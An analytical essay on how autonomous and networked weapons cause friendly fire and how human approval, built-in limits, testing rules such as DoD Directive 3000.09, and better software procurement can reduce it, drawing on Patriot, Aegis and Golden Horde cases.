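If *N* weapons share a flaw, each fires *r* times a minute, and a person takes *t* minutes to stop them, they can fire up to *N* × *r* × *t* shots. For 40 weapons firing once a minute for five minutes, that is

40 × 1 × 5 = 200.

Stopping the weapons after one minute would limit the total to 40 shots. Loading each weapon with only three missiles would limit it to 120, even if nobody intervened.

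These figures are upper limits, because friendly forces have to be within reach and something has to trigger the flaw. A shared flaw is most dangerous when a shared input, such as a date or a false track, triggers it everywhere at the same moment. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. By contrast, the IFF flaw that the US Navy found across its fleet was intermittent and did not affect every display at once.

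The fifth premise is the weakest in a networked force. Soldiers looking at the same false track are much more likely to reach the same conclusion than soldiers making separate observations. Near Karbala in 2003, the crews of two Patriot batteries and their command post all came to believe that the same missile was approaching.

### What human approval can and cannot stop

People took part in the known shootdowns and still fired on false information. The crew that destroyed the Tornado accepted the computer's label and approved the launch, which is good evidence that human approval may fail to stop a first mistake. The Karbala shootdown is weaker evidence. Scharre counts it as a case with a human in the loop, but the battery was in automatic mode, and by Hawley's account the officer thought he was only preparing to fire, so nobody knowingly approved the shot. The case is a reason to make controls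 clearer, but it is little evidence of whether an informed person would have refused to fire.

Scharre defends human involvement mainly as a way to stop a system from repeating a mistake. After each Patriot shootdown, people regained control of the system, and the errors did not multiply. He considers it entirely possible that a fully autonomous Patriot would have repeated the Tornado error, but thinks the rare cause of the Karbala shootdown would probably not have recurred. The hundreds of false tracks that Riggs reported suggest that Scharre was too optimistic about Karbala. Riggs's account of the officers who checked the data on the second jet and held fire, if accurate, supports Scharre's general argument better than Scharre's own example does.

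Later incidents give less reason to expect people to keep a mistake from being repeated. Gettysburg fired a second missile about a minute after the first, and the strike group's staff was slow to order a cease-fire. If one pilot shot down all three F-15Es over Kuwait, a person made the same mistake three times in a row. People can stop a repeated error only if they learn about the first one, and near Karbala the screens wrongly showed that a missile had been destroyed.

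Suppose each of the 40 weapons has its own operator, and operators approve nine in ten false targets. In the first minute they approve 36 wrong shots, only slightly fewer than the 40 that autonomous weapons would fire. If the operators then learn that the targets were friendly and stop, the total stays at 36 instead of rising to 200. Nearly all the reduction comes from the operators learning of the error, rather than from their rejecting individual targets.

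Defenders also argue that people notice things a system was not built to detect. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was using knowledge of strategy that no sensor could have given the computer. But he was interpreting a warning, not approving a shot, and his reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

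An incident over Serbia in April 1999 is closer to ordinary combat. The crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a radar. Seconds before impact, the crew recognised the outline of a church in pictures from the weapon's nose camera and steered it into an empty field. This incident supports giving the shooter a live view of the target as evidence separate from the coordinates, because an officer who only confirmed the coordinates would have let the weapon hit the church.

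Human approval helps less when decisions must be made quickly. Scharre points out that a person working with a chess computer adds nothing, and may make the play worse, when each move has to be made in 30 to 60 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Human approval is therefore least useful in air defence, where returning friendly jets are at risk, and most useful in planned strikes on slow or fixed targets.

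American doctrine may be moving towards requiring less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The manual refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would replace systems in which a person starts each action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the passage in the manual concerns future systems. If people only monitored the weapons, the five minutes in the example above would matter much more, because the weapons would no longer wait for human approval.

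### Limits built into the weapon

The simplest limit is on where and for how long a weapon can search. The HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and a crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for radars. If both weapons' seekers mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a friendly radar, and its operators might be unable to call it back. Each weapon can still destroy only one radar. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could repeat the mistake, so Scharre ranks it the most dangerous of the three.

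Tight limits on where and how long a weapon can search also protect enemy targets. A radar crew that switches off for five minutes may survive a HARM missile but not a Harpy, which can loiter until the radar comes back on. An area limit also depends on the weapon measuring its own position correctly. If false satellite signals shift that measurement three kilometres to the east, the weapon will search an area three kilometres too far west. False satellite signals do not affect a time limit that runs on the weapon's own clock.

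A cap on the number of shots limits the damage even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Stock markets have a similar safeguard. After automated trading worsened a crash in May 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when a price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. If each of the 40 weapons had to stop after one shot until a person reset it, the flaw could cause at most 40 shots. But a ship facing ten missiles cannot stop after five shots and wait for a reset, and an enemy could send cheap decoys first to use up the allowance. If jamming blocked the reset, the weapon could not fire again after its first shot.

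Separate confirmation requires a second source to support the identification before the weapon fires. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, combines two such checks. Its software marks a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft it is tracking, and an operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the area is clear. The software is better at tracking aircraft, but the operator may notice something its designers did not expect. Requiring confirmation also means that more real threats are missed. If two independent sensors each recognise a real missile 90 per cent of the time, both will do so only 81 per cent of the time, so the share of missiles that get through rises from 10 to 19 per cent. If jamming cuts the link to the second sensor, no missiles can be confirmed.

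Target reports should expire, because targets move. A truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 450 metres in 30 seconds, so a weapon that flies to coordinates should reject a 30-second-old report of the truck's position unless something else is still tracking the truck. However, an enemy who uses jamming to delay every report by 30 seconds can then leave the weapon with no valid targets.

Friendly positions need different treatment because when software deletes an old friendly report, the ship or convoy it described becomes an unidentified object. This is how Gettysburg came to mistake two jets for missiles. It is safer to keep the friendly label and widen the area in which the unit might be, although this also protects an enemy in that area.

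Isolating a suspect node carries a similar risk. If a ship starts sending false tracks and the network rejects everything it transmits, including its own position, other ships may stop identifying it as friendly. They should reject its target reports but keep it on their displays, checking its position with their own radars in case an enemy has captured its credentials. An attacker could also exploit isolation by making a reliable radar aircraft look faulty, which would remove it from the network without shooting it down. Under heavy jamming, a rule that isolates silent or erratic nodes could cut off most of the force.

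### Golden Horde and the fail-safe point

A safe default is the action a weapon falls back on when something goes wrong. The US Air Force saw one work in December 2020, in the first flight test of Golden Horde, a programme for bombs that share data and divide targets among themselves. An F-16 released two small glide bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the programme, the bombs communicated with each other, detected a GPS jammer, determined from preloaded rules that it was not the highest-priority target, and selected two targets that ranked higher.

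The bombs hit neither. Somebody had loaded the software incorrectly, so the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both flew to a fail-safe location that planners had chosen beforehand. This is direct evidence that a preset default can contain a fault in real weapons, but it is narrow because the fault left the bombs without new instructions. If the same mistake had given them a wrong but valid location, it would not have triggered the default.

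In a war, troops may move onto a fail-safe point after planners have chosen it, just as troops moved out of the no-fire zones in Afghanistan and Iraq. Tests don't reproduce this risk if the point on the range stays empty. An enemy who can trigger the default by jamming can also use it to divert bombs. A drone can circle or return, but a bomb has to come down somewhere. Even circling can end in friendly fire. When jamming cut the link to a Ukrainian crew's Switchblade, it circled at a fallback point and its own side shot it down.

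### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Several of these limits appear in American policy, whose main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires the design of a weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise when deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. It does not require a person to approve each shot, although many people believe it does.

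The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, which includes friendly fire. It lists causes of failure that include human error, coding errors, poor communications, jamming, spoofing, and enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration of the supply chain, so the policy covers both faulty and compromised weapons. The military has to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, but the directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the objectives of the mission. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

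A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Controls that met this standard would have made it clear to the officer near Karbala that "ready" would cause the system to fire.

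The testing rules call for realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and for analysis of unexpected behaviour. Changes made after the first round of operational testing need further tests to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The more harm that interference with a weapon could cause, the stronger its protection must be. Designers must build in cybersecurity and safeguards against tampering, and testers must repeatedly check that the weapon can survive a cyber-attack. Any AI in the weapon must withstand deliberate attacks and spoofing. Once the weapon is in service, someone must watch for changes in its surroundings, use and data inputs that could lead to failure.

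Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if they fire only at objects such as missiles, not at people, but they must still meet the testing and design rules. Patriot batteries and warships defend against such attacks, and they have fired on friendly jets in Iraq and the Red Sea. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases.

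The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a radar aircraft that sends a false track, or an AI agent that wrongly reports that a patrol has left a village, unless the agent counts as part of a weapon. The rule on monitoring data inputs only partly covers these cases, because it puts the duty on whoever fields the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system, which would bring the radar aircraft and the agent under the same tests as the missile.

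### The revision ordered in 2026

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS reports that on 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, so the requirements above are those of the 2023 version.

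The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that a revision could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. He wrote a week after the order and was addressing a possible revision, not an actual text. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes the more modest step of tightening terms that people often confuse, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help because these definitions determine which weapons need senior approval.

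A yearly review would let officials add lessons from cases such as Gettysburg within months, but it would also give them a regular chance to drop a test that had slowed a popular weapon.

### Zero trust and the Army's prototype network

Under zero-trust security, no user, device or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. The system checks each request, grants only the access the task needs, and keeps a record. The Pentagon adopted a zero-trust strategy in 2022, mainly for its information networks. Directive 3000.09 requires cybersecurity for weapons but does not prescribe zero trust.

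In a weapons network, zero trust would mainly limit how far an intruder could get from one compromised node. Someone who had taken over a supply truck's computer could report the truck's position but could not alter a cruiser's tracks. Zero trust does not stop a trusted node from sending a wrong value within its own authority, as the controller near Kandahar did. If a ship has to contact a distant server to verify each sender, jamming the server's link also blocks good reports along with bad ones. Storing permissions on the ship avoids the need to contact the server, but a stored permission may remain valid after an enemy captures the drone that holds it.

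An Army memo of September 2025 described a system without such controls, an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control. The system connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and the defence company Anduril was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype a very high security risk. According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

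The Army replied that the memo was part of its normal process for finding weaknesses and that it had since dealt with them. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Security reviews are meant to find such problems in prototypes, and the memo did not report an actual intrusion. The missing records still matter for friendly fire, because if an intruder in such a system changed a friendly position, investigators might be unable to tell the change from a soldier's typing error.

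### Two drones that disagree

Secure weapons that each pass their own tests can still endanger friendly forces when they work together. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like a tank among trees, and a commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with high confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents the drones from contacting a human, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

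Drones that disagree about whether a target is friendly could settle the disagreement in at least three ways. They could defer to the surveillance drone, which may have better sensors. They could stop if any drone identifies the target as friendly. Or each could follow its own maker's rules, in which case one may attack while the other holds back. Each drone might have passed every test on its own, because a test with one drone cannot produce a disagreement.

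CNAS therefore recommends adding behavioural standards to the existing technical ones. A technical standard lets two drones exchange the words "friendly" and "hostile". A behavioural standard would specify what they should do when one reports "friendly" and the other "hostile", much as training gives soldiers from different units a common procedure. CNAS also recommends that the services test such systems for compatibility, use common simulation tools, and appoint leaders to make sure separate programmes produce systems that can work together.

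These proposals would catch conflicts between systems that each work as designed. On the Navy's drone boats, for example, the onboard systems reportedly failed to communicate properly with outside autonomy software. The proposals might also have exposed the mismatch between American jets and the Patriots' settings, since the Tornado's crew followed flight procedures that did not account for where the batteries were. Behavioural standards would not help if both drones mistook the carrier for a tank.

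Too much standardisation can easily remove that protection. The two drones in the story disagree because different companies built them, and the disagreement is the only warning anyone gets. If the services gave both drones the same recognition software, they would agree more often but might make the same mistakes. A common rule for handling disagreements therefore helps only if the drones' software stays different enough to produce them.

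Common simulation tools carry a similar risk. CrowdStrike's checking program missed the faulty file in 2024 because it was built on the same wrong assumption about the number of inputs. If every company tests in the same simulated forest, an error in the simulation may lead to the same flaw in every drone. CNAS recommends live tests alongside simulations, which would reduce this danger. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of drone types. Ten types can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before accounting for weather, jamming or a second version of the software.

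A standard also has to specify what a drone should do when it receives no messages from the others. In the story, the drones can still talk to each other. If jamming cut that link too, the drone that identified the carrier as a tank would not know that the other had identified it as friendly. Requiring both to agree before either attacks would save the carrier, but it would also let an enemy with a good jammer protect its tanks.

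### Accidents that begin in procurement

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces military accidents to how armed forces buy software. In *Machine Failing*, he contrasts this explanation with two older theories. The first is that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, a view Scharre applies to autonomous weapons. The second is that well-trained organisations with a strong safety culture can prevent accidents. Ding argues that both theories begin their analysis too late, after the weapon has entered service.

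American military software has mostly been developed through a "waterfall" process, in which a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system. Users give their views near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: the controls are confusing, developers don't learn how people will use the system, and known faults remain because fixing them has become too expensive.

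The Aegis system on USS Vincennes is one of his examples of poor feedback. An engineer who worked on it recalled that the developers sent the Navy a written specification and the Navy came back for a single meeting of a few hours. Hawley said an insect could change the settings on one early Patriot control panel by landing on it. The Army had already paid for the panel and fielded it anyway.

A fatal Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows how developers can misjudge the way crews will use a system. A small timing error made the Patriot less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for long periods. The crews did, and the Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran.

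In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's touch-screen controls had left the crew confused about which station was steering and which controlled each propeller. The Navy surveyed its crews about the system only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding uses the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 as a contrasting case. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit, which builds software in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours while talking to users.

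The accident cases are good evidence of particular faults but weaker evidence that the waterfall process raises the risk of accidents, because Ding chose cases where accidents had happened. The process was standard for decades, so it probably also produced many systems that never caused a serious accident. Without counting those, nobody can say how much it raises the risk. The Kabul case is a single success over 17 days, with no weapons involved, as Ding partly acknowledges.

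Earlier feedback from users would be most likely to catch confusing controls, unrealistic assumptions about how crews work, and faults that operators already know about. It might have produced a Patriot profile that fitted the missiles Iraq had, or a warning to Aegis operators when a track number changed. It would have helped less with the false tracks near Karbala, which Ding accepts were hard to predict, and not at all with the Tornado's probable power failure. It also does not protect against an attacker who has studied the finished software longer than its users have.

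Building software in short cycles also carries a risk. If each release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a dangerous flaw, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent with one release a year and about 5 per cent with weekly releases. Small releases are probably safer than large ones, and frequent releases correct old faults sooner, but the rule that changes need fresh safety tests is harder to follow weekly than yearly.

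The Pentagon now plans to move in Ding's direction. In September 2026 it began Project Agincourt, which is to develop a buying process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The plan also emphasises rapid testing and fielding, so its effect on weapon safety depends on whether a user's complaint can still delay a delivery.

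New Pentagon software rules took effect the same month. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Developers must also record which AI models they used, which would help investigators find other programs with the same flaw. Yet the rules make reusing existing software the department's default. Reuse saves money and gives many programs well-tested code, but when a flaw survives the tests, more weapons are likely to have it.
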